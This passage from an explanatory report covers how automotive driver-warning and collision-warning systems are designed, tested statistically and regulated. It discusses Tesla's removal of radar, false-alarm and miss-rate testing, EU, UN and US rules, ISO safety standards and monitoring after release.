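Musk's published reason for dropping radar is about false signals. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes a post in which he wrote that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduced SNR" (the signal-to-noise ratio). Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports that Musk conceded in private messages to Electrek's editor that high-resolution radar with vision would be better than vision alone. He argued that no such radar existed, which the editor disputes.

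The argument has some merit for a system that blends both sensors into one estimate, since a radar that reports a bridge as an obstacle can cause needless braking. It is weaker against using radar only to check the cameras. If the radar repeatedly tracks a moving vehicle ahead and the cameras show an empty road, the car can tell the driver that the sensors disagree without braking or determining which sensor is right. The case for this check is weaker for stationary objects, because radar gives many false returns for them.

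NHTSA has asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. Electrek infers from the title that the document almost certainly contains evidence that radar detects situations that cameras miss. That is plausible, but the document is not public, and its title is weak evidence of what Tesla knew.

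### Consistency over time

A third defence is to check whether objects appear or disappear in ways that real vehicles can't. If the system has tracked a car ahead for ten seconds and the track suddenly ends, the car has probably turned off, moved out of view or disappeared into glare. Unless the software can confirm one of the first two, it can keep the car's last known position for a while and alert the driver. The same check flags as suspect any object that appears in the middle of the road without having approached from anywhere, as a projected image does.

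A remembered position, like an old lane estimate, is useful only briefly. If the other vehicle has since changed speed or direction, the alarm may be false or late. Slow changes, such as fog thickening over several minutes, are even harder to detect because each frame is consistent with the one before.

In NHTSA's description of the Tesla crashes, FSD "lost track of or never detected" a lead vehicle. This defence can help only in the first case, where the lost vehicle leaves a broken track that software can detect. If the cameras never detected the vehicle, there is no track, and the frames are consistent with one another because they all show an empty road.

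## Testing a threshold and meeting the rules

A test of a warning system is informative only if the developers have stopped changing it. They freeze the model, calibration map, threshold, persistence rule and fallback, and then run the whole system on recordings they didn't use to set any of them. Those recordings should come from different drivers and trips. Repeated attempts also weaken a test. If developers try 20 unrelated variants on the same recordings and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 64%.

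### What to measure

Developers should count false alarms per hour of ordinary driving, the unit used for an alarm budget. They should count misses per case that warrants a warning, and most of those cases have to come from a separate dataset in which hazards are common. They can then estimate precision by combining the two rates with how often such cases occur on the road.

Lead time is how long before the danger a warning comes. The share of warnings that come early enough for the driver to act is a better measure than the average lead time. If half the warnings come 4 seconds before impact and half come 0.5 seconds before, the average is 2.25 seconds, but half the warnings come too late for the driver to act.

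Coverage affects how the other results should be read. Suppose a system gives no false alarms in a 300-hour test but is unavailable for 60 of those hours. The test then provides only 240 hours of evidence about false alarms. Suppose also that 20 of 100 test hazards occur while the system is unavailable, and it misses 4 of the other 80. Its miss rate is 5% when it is working, but it gives no warning for 24% of all the hazards.

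Testers also need all of these results for each group of drivers and each set of conditions, at the threshold the production car will use. A system tuned separately for drivers with glasses during the test, but not in the car, would seem to perform better than it does.

### How many hours and how many hazards

If false alarms are independent and occur at a constant rate of r per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

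r = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

With no false alarms in 300 representative hours, the upper bound is 0.01 per hour, or one per 100 hours. Even a few false alarms make the test much longer:

| False alarms in the test | Upper bound after 300 hours | Hours needed for a bound of one per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One per 100 hours | 300 |
| 1 | One per 63 hours | 474 |
| 2 | One per 48 hours | 630 |
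| 5 | One per 29 hours | 1,051 |

A good system can easily fail such a test. If its true rate is one false alarm per 300 hours, a third of the maximum allowed, it has only a 37% chance of completing 300 hours without one. To have a 90% chance, it would need a true rate of about one per 2,850 hours. Manufacturers who expect a few false alarms should therefore plan a longer test from the start, rather than extend it after a bad result.

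The independence assumption matters as much as the number of hours. Suppose the system gives constant false alarms to 5% of drivers, perhaps because of their glasses, and none to anyone else. If ten drivers complete 30 hours each, there is a 60% chance that none of them is affected. If 60 drivers complete five hours each, the total is still 300 hours, but that chance falls to about 5%, so the test is much more likely to reveal the problem.

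Miss rates are harder to establish because developers have to collect enough hazards, not just enough hours of driving. To show with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than 1% of the cases that warrant a warning, they need about 300 such cases without a miss. Collecting them in ordinary traffic takes about 1,800 hours if one occurs every six hours, and 300,000 hours if one occurs every 1,000 hours. Someone also has to find the cases without relying on the system's own warnings.

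Developers stage hazards on test tracks or in simulators, or search recordings for near misses. This provides enough cases to measure a miss rate, but that rate applies to the mix of hazards tested. A system that always detects a dummy crossing in daylight may still miss a person in dark clothes at night.

### When correct warnings count as false

Labels can distort a test even when the sample is large. Sapundzhi (2026) evaluated a prototype that combines collision, lane and driver monitoring and is intended for a small, inexpensive computer. An automated benchmark ran it on 2,844 video sequences derived from dashcam footage. The chosen configuration had a recall (detection rate) of 90.72%, but false alarms were at 76.04–82.64% according to the benchmark.

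Sapundzhi rejects that figure as an estimate of false alarms. The benchmark counted a warning as false if no crash followed, and the clips are mostly near misses, so warnings about real close calls were counted as false. A collision warning that did have such a high false-alarm rate would be useless.

The prototype's recall, F1 and accuracy imply that about 1,414 of the clips were labelled as needing no warning, and that it warned in about 1,075 of them. How many of those warnings were really false depends on how many of the 1,414 clips were close calls, which only relabelling can establish. Assuming the prototype detected close calls as often as crashes, its false-alarm rate on the remaining clips would be about 17% if 80% of the 1,414 were close calls, and about 54% if 60% were.

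Developers should label each warning by whether it was justified when it sounded, not by whether a crash followed. Otherwise, a correct warning that made the driver brake in time would be counted as a false alarm.

Even with better labels, these clips couldn't provide a rate per hour, because they contain so little ordinary driving. Sapundzhi's manual review of 113 scenarios found five nuisance alerts during close motorway overtaking, but it also can't provide an hourly rate, because it doesn't give the number of driving hours. The prototype gave timely warnings in 47 of 50 conflicts with traffic ahead, but three misses in 50 are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 17%. Across all 113 scenarios, it detected only 60.2% at least 1.5 seconds before the conflict.

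### Trigger values and pass marks

The main rules for driver warnings specify when a warning must come and how to test it:

| Rule | Trigger | How a system passes |
|---|---|---|
| EU drowsiness rule, 2021/1341 | Sleepiness level 8, with level 7 optional | Average sensitivity above 40%, or a lower confidence bound above 20% |
| EU distraction rule, 2023/2590 | Looking down for 3.5 s from 50 km/h, or 6 s from 20 km/h | No gaze target missed in the first test and both retests |
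| UN Regulation 171 | Eyes off the road or hands off the wheel for 5 s, above 10 km/h | Audit, track tests and road tests |
| US standard FMVSS 127 | An imminent collision with a vehicle or pedestrian ahead | Staged collision and false-activation tests |
| Euro NCAP 2026 | Eyes closed for 1–2 s (microsleep) or at least 3 s (sleep) | Points towards a rating, with no legal duty |

In the drowsiness test, the European Commission requires at least ten participants, who rate their sleepiness about every five minutes. A warning counts as correct if the rating before or after it is 7 or higher. On an open road, the pass marks are lower, at 35% for the average and 17.5% for the confidence bound. The Commission prefers the confidence bound because it is meant to ensure that the system works for nearly all drivers, but manufacturers can choose the average.

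Ten participants provide weak evidence. If each has one drowsy episode, the system must detect at least five of the ten to exceed 40%. A system that detects 30% of episodes on average has a 15% chance of doing so, while one that detects 50% has a 38% chance of falling short. The rules set no numerical limit on false alarms, so a system that chimed every five minutes regardless of the driver's state would score 100%. Only the general duty to minimise errors and the approval authority's judgement could prevent its approval.

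The distraction rule has a different weakness, because a system can miss a distraction at first and still pass. The European Commission's test covers up to 14 places where a driver might look, such as the lap, the gear shifter and the central screen, if they lie within the monitored area. The test driver looks at each one at two speeds, and the system has an extra half-second to respond. If it misses a target, it gets up to two retests and fails only if it misses both. The Commission justifies the retests by citing the uncertainties inherent in all these systems.

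A system that misses 20% of long downward glances at random has a 0.8% chance of missing three in a row. It would therefore have about an 80% chance of passing a spot check of 14 targets at two speeds. The spot check is much better at finding a target that the system always misses, such as one that the steering wheel hides from the camera.

By default, the test driver also has no glasses, hat, mask or beard, though the manufacturer may allow them. Manufacturers must separately provide evidence that the system works for a representative part of the driving population. The spot check therefore leaves out some of the conditions in the Hyundai complaint, and the manufacturer provides the evidence on them.

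The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, has adopted international versions of both rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026) and *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026) record votes of 35 to 0 each for Regulation 182 on drowsiness and Regulation 183 on distraction. According to an EU decision on EUR-Lex, the new UN regulations will bind the EU.

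### Assisted driving and false activation

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. Its original version requires a first warning after at most five seconds with the driver's eyes off the road. The warning must intensify within three more seconds and tell the driver to take control within another five. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must start bringing itself to a safe stop at most ten seconds after the first intensified warning. A car that used all the permitted time would start the stop 18 seconds after the driver looked away, having travelled 500 metres at 100 km/h.

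The limit for hands off the wheel is also five seconds, but the system can wait up to five more if it confirms that the driver is watching the road. An error by the eye camera can therefore delay the hands-on warning too.

The UNECE regulation treats a driver as attentive again after a look at the road of "sufficient duration", which must be at least 200 milliseconds. That minimum is as short as the glance that reset BlueCruise's timer in San Antonio. Manufacturers must also deal with repeated short glances away, for example by requiring a longer look at the road, but the regulation does not specify how long these glances may total. Since 2023, Euro NCAP has awarded points for a warning when short glances away total ten seconds within half a minute.

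Mütze (2024), in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, argued that five seconds is too long, citing a 2006 study of everyday driving in which glances away of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. Mütze also objected to the EU's six-second limit at lower speeds, where pedestrians and cyclists are more common. This objection is persuasive because, under the EU limits, a driver at 49 km/h can look down for 82 metres before a warning is due, compared with 49 metres at 50 km/h. But the 2006 study measured the danger of glances, not the effect of warnings. A two-second trigger would produce many more alerts, and drivers who find them annoying can switch the EU distraction warning off.

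FMVSS 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024, covers automatic emergency braking and collision warning. The eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, defines the warning as an auditory and visual signal meant to make the driver act immediately to avoid a crash ahead. 4activeSystems' *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* lists the standard's two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and in the other it passes between two vehicles outside its lane. At 80 km/h, automatic braking must not add 0.25 g or more of deceleration to any braking by the driver.

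The limit applies only to braking, so a car wouldn't fail either test for a needless chime. The tests also can't show how often false activations occur. A car that brakes needlessly once every 100 hours would almost certainly pass, unless steel plates or parked vehicles triggered the braking. 4activeSystems, which sells test equipment, gives September 2029 as the compliance date for most manufacturers.

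None of these rules requires a confidence score, calibrated or not. They specify how the system must behave, such as how soon it must warn the driver or what share of drowsy episodes it must detect. This is reasonable for an approval test, because recalibrating a model needn't change any of its warnings. But since the rules for drowsiness, distraction and assisted driving set no numerical limit on false warnings, a manufacturer can meet them with a threshold so low that drivers turn the warnings off.

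### The safety argument

A short approval test doesn't give enough reason to believe that the chosen threshold is safe, and safety standards address this gap. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a camera works as designed but can't see through glare. Developers following the standard must identify the conditions that trigger such hazards, including foreseeable misuse by the driver, and reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous situations to an acceptable level.

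Developers have to set an acceptance criterion and then a validation target that would show the criterion is met. For instance, the criterion might be fewer than one false alarm per 100 hours, and the target 300 hours of representative driving without one. These numbers aren't in ISO 21448, so developers must justify their own. They also have to justify how a threshold affects missed warnings, since a system that never warned would meet this target.

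ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this approach to machine learning. It calls for safety requirements for the model, evidence that the data cover the intended conditions, and an argument connecting the test results to the safety claim, and it also covers monitoring in use. If a gate relies on a score of 0.9 meaning a 90% probability, developers need evidence that the model is calibrated near that score in the relevant conditions. If they chose the threshold by counting errors on recorded drives, they need evidence about those errors instead. Neither standard sets a maximum calibration error.

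The EU AI Act (2024) applies to vehicle safety systems mostly indirectly. It classes AI safety components in type-approved vehicles as high-risk, but exempts them from most of the direct duties for high-risk systems. Instead, when the European Commission writes new type-approval rules, it must take into account the Act's high-risk requirements, which include risk management, human oversight and a declaration of the system's accuracy. Until the Commission adds these requirements to the vehicle rules, the Act doesn't itself oblige a manufacturer to publish the accuracy of a drowsiness warning. A voice assistant that isn't a safety component falls under the Act's ordinary provisions, such as the duty to make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI system.

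### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the system runs in real cars and records when it would have warned, but the driver hears nothing. Developers can measure false alarms over many hours without annoying drivers. The drowsiness rule similarly recommends muting the warnings during validation so that they don't wake the participant before the next rating.

Silent trials are less suited to finding misses, because someone has to examine the moments when the system would have stayed silent. Developers can reduce the work by starting with scores just below the threshold. In the bell-curve version of the eye-camera example, the 1,260 stretches with scores up to one unit below the threshold are 13% of the silent ones, but they contain almost nine of the ten misses. They would not include stretches where a driver's sunglasses produce a very low score, so developers also need to label a random sample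 of the remaining stretches.

A silent trial also can't show how drivers respond to warnings. Once warnings are audible, some drivers will react late, rely too much on the system or switch it off. The next stage therefore has to be a limited release with audible warnings and the threshold still frozen.

### Monitoring after release

A large fleet makes changes in the number of alerts easy to detect. If 10,000 cars each drive an hour a day and the false-alarm rate is one per 100 hours, the fleet produces about 100 false alarms a day. An update that doubled the rate would be obvious almost immediately. An increase in misses is much harder to see. If the eye camera missed 20 closures instead of 10, its warnings would fall only from 288 to 278.

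The manufacturer therefore needs other evidence, such as cases of hard braking without a warning, owner complaints, and labelled samples from volunteers. Both EU rules allow the system to continuously record and retain only the data it needs to function, within a closed-loop system. This protects drivers from constant surveillance, but it makes it difficult to justify routinely collecting cabin video.

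UN Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to notify the approval authority as soon as practical about crashes that involve the assistance system and cause an injury needing medical help or deploy an airbag. At least once a year, they must also report the distance driven, how often the car had to respond to an unavailable driver, and how often the system switched itself off. The required list does not include false or missed warnings, so a distraction that the system missed would not appear in it if no crash followed.

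The regulation requires a software identifier, and separate results when a significant change affects the reported data. This would help establish which cars had which software version, one of the questions in the Tesla investigation. Authorities can also share what they learn. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2025) records the adoption of guidance on exchanging incident information through a common database.

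A further proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would require crash recorders to store whether the distraction and drowsiness warnings were switched on and how many seconds had passed since the last distraction warning. Investigators could then distinguish a driver who ignored a warning from one who never received it. To find out why the system gave no warning, they would also need the confidence score and the threshold.

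Regulators have extended the rules faster than field evidence has accumulated. In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed a further revision of Regulation 171. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026) warns that the revision allows cars to start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, including on motorways with the driver's hands off the wheel. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that each revision added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies, and the working party's chair invited delegations to supply safety data. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) reports that the revision was adopted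 that June.
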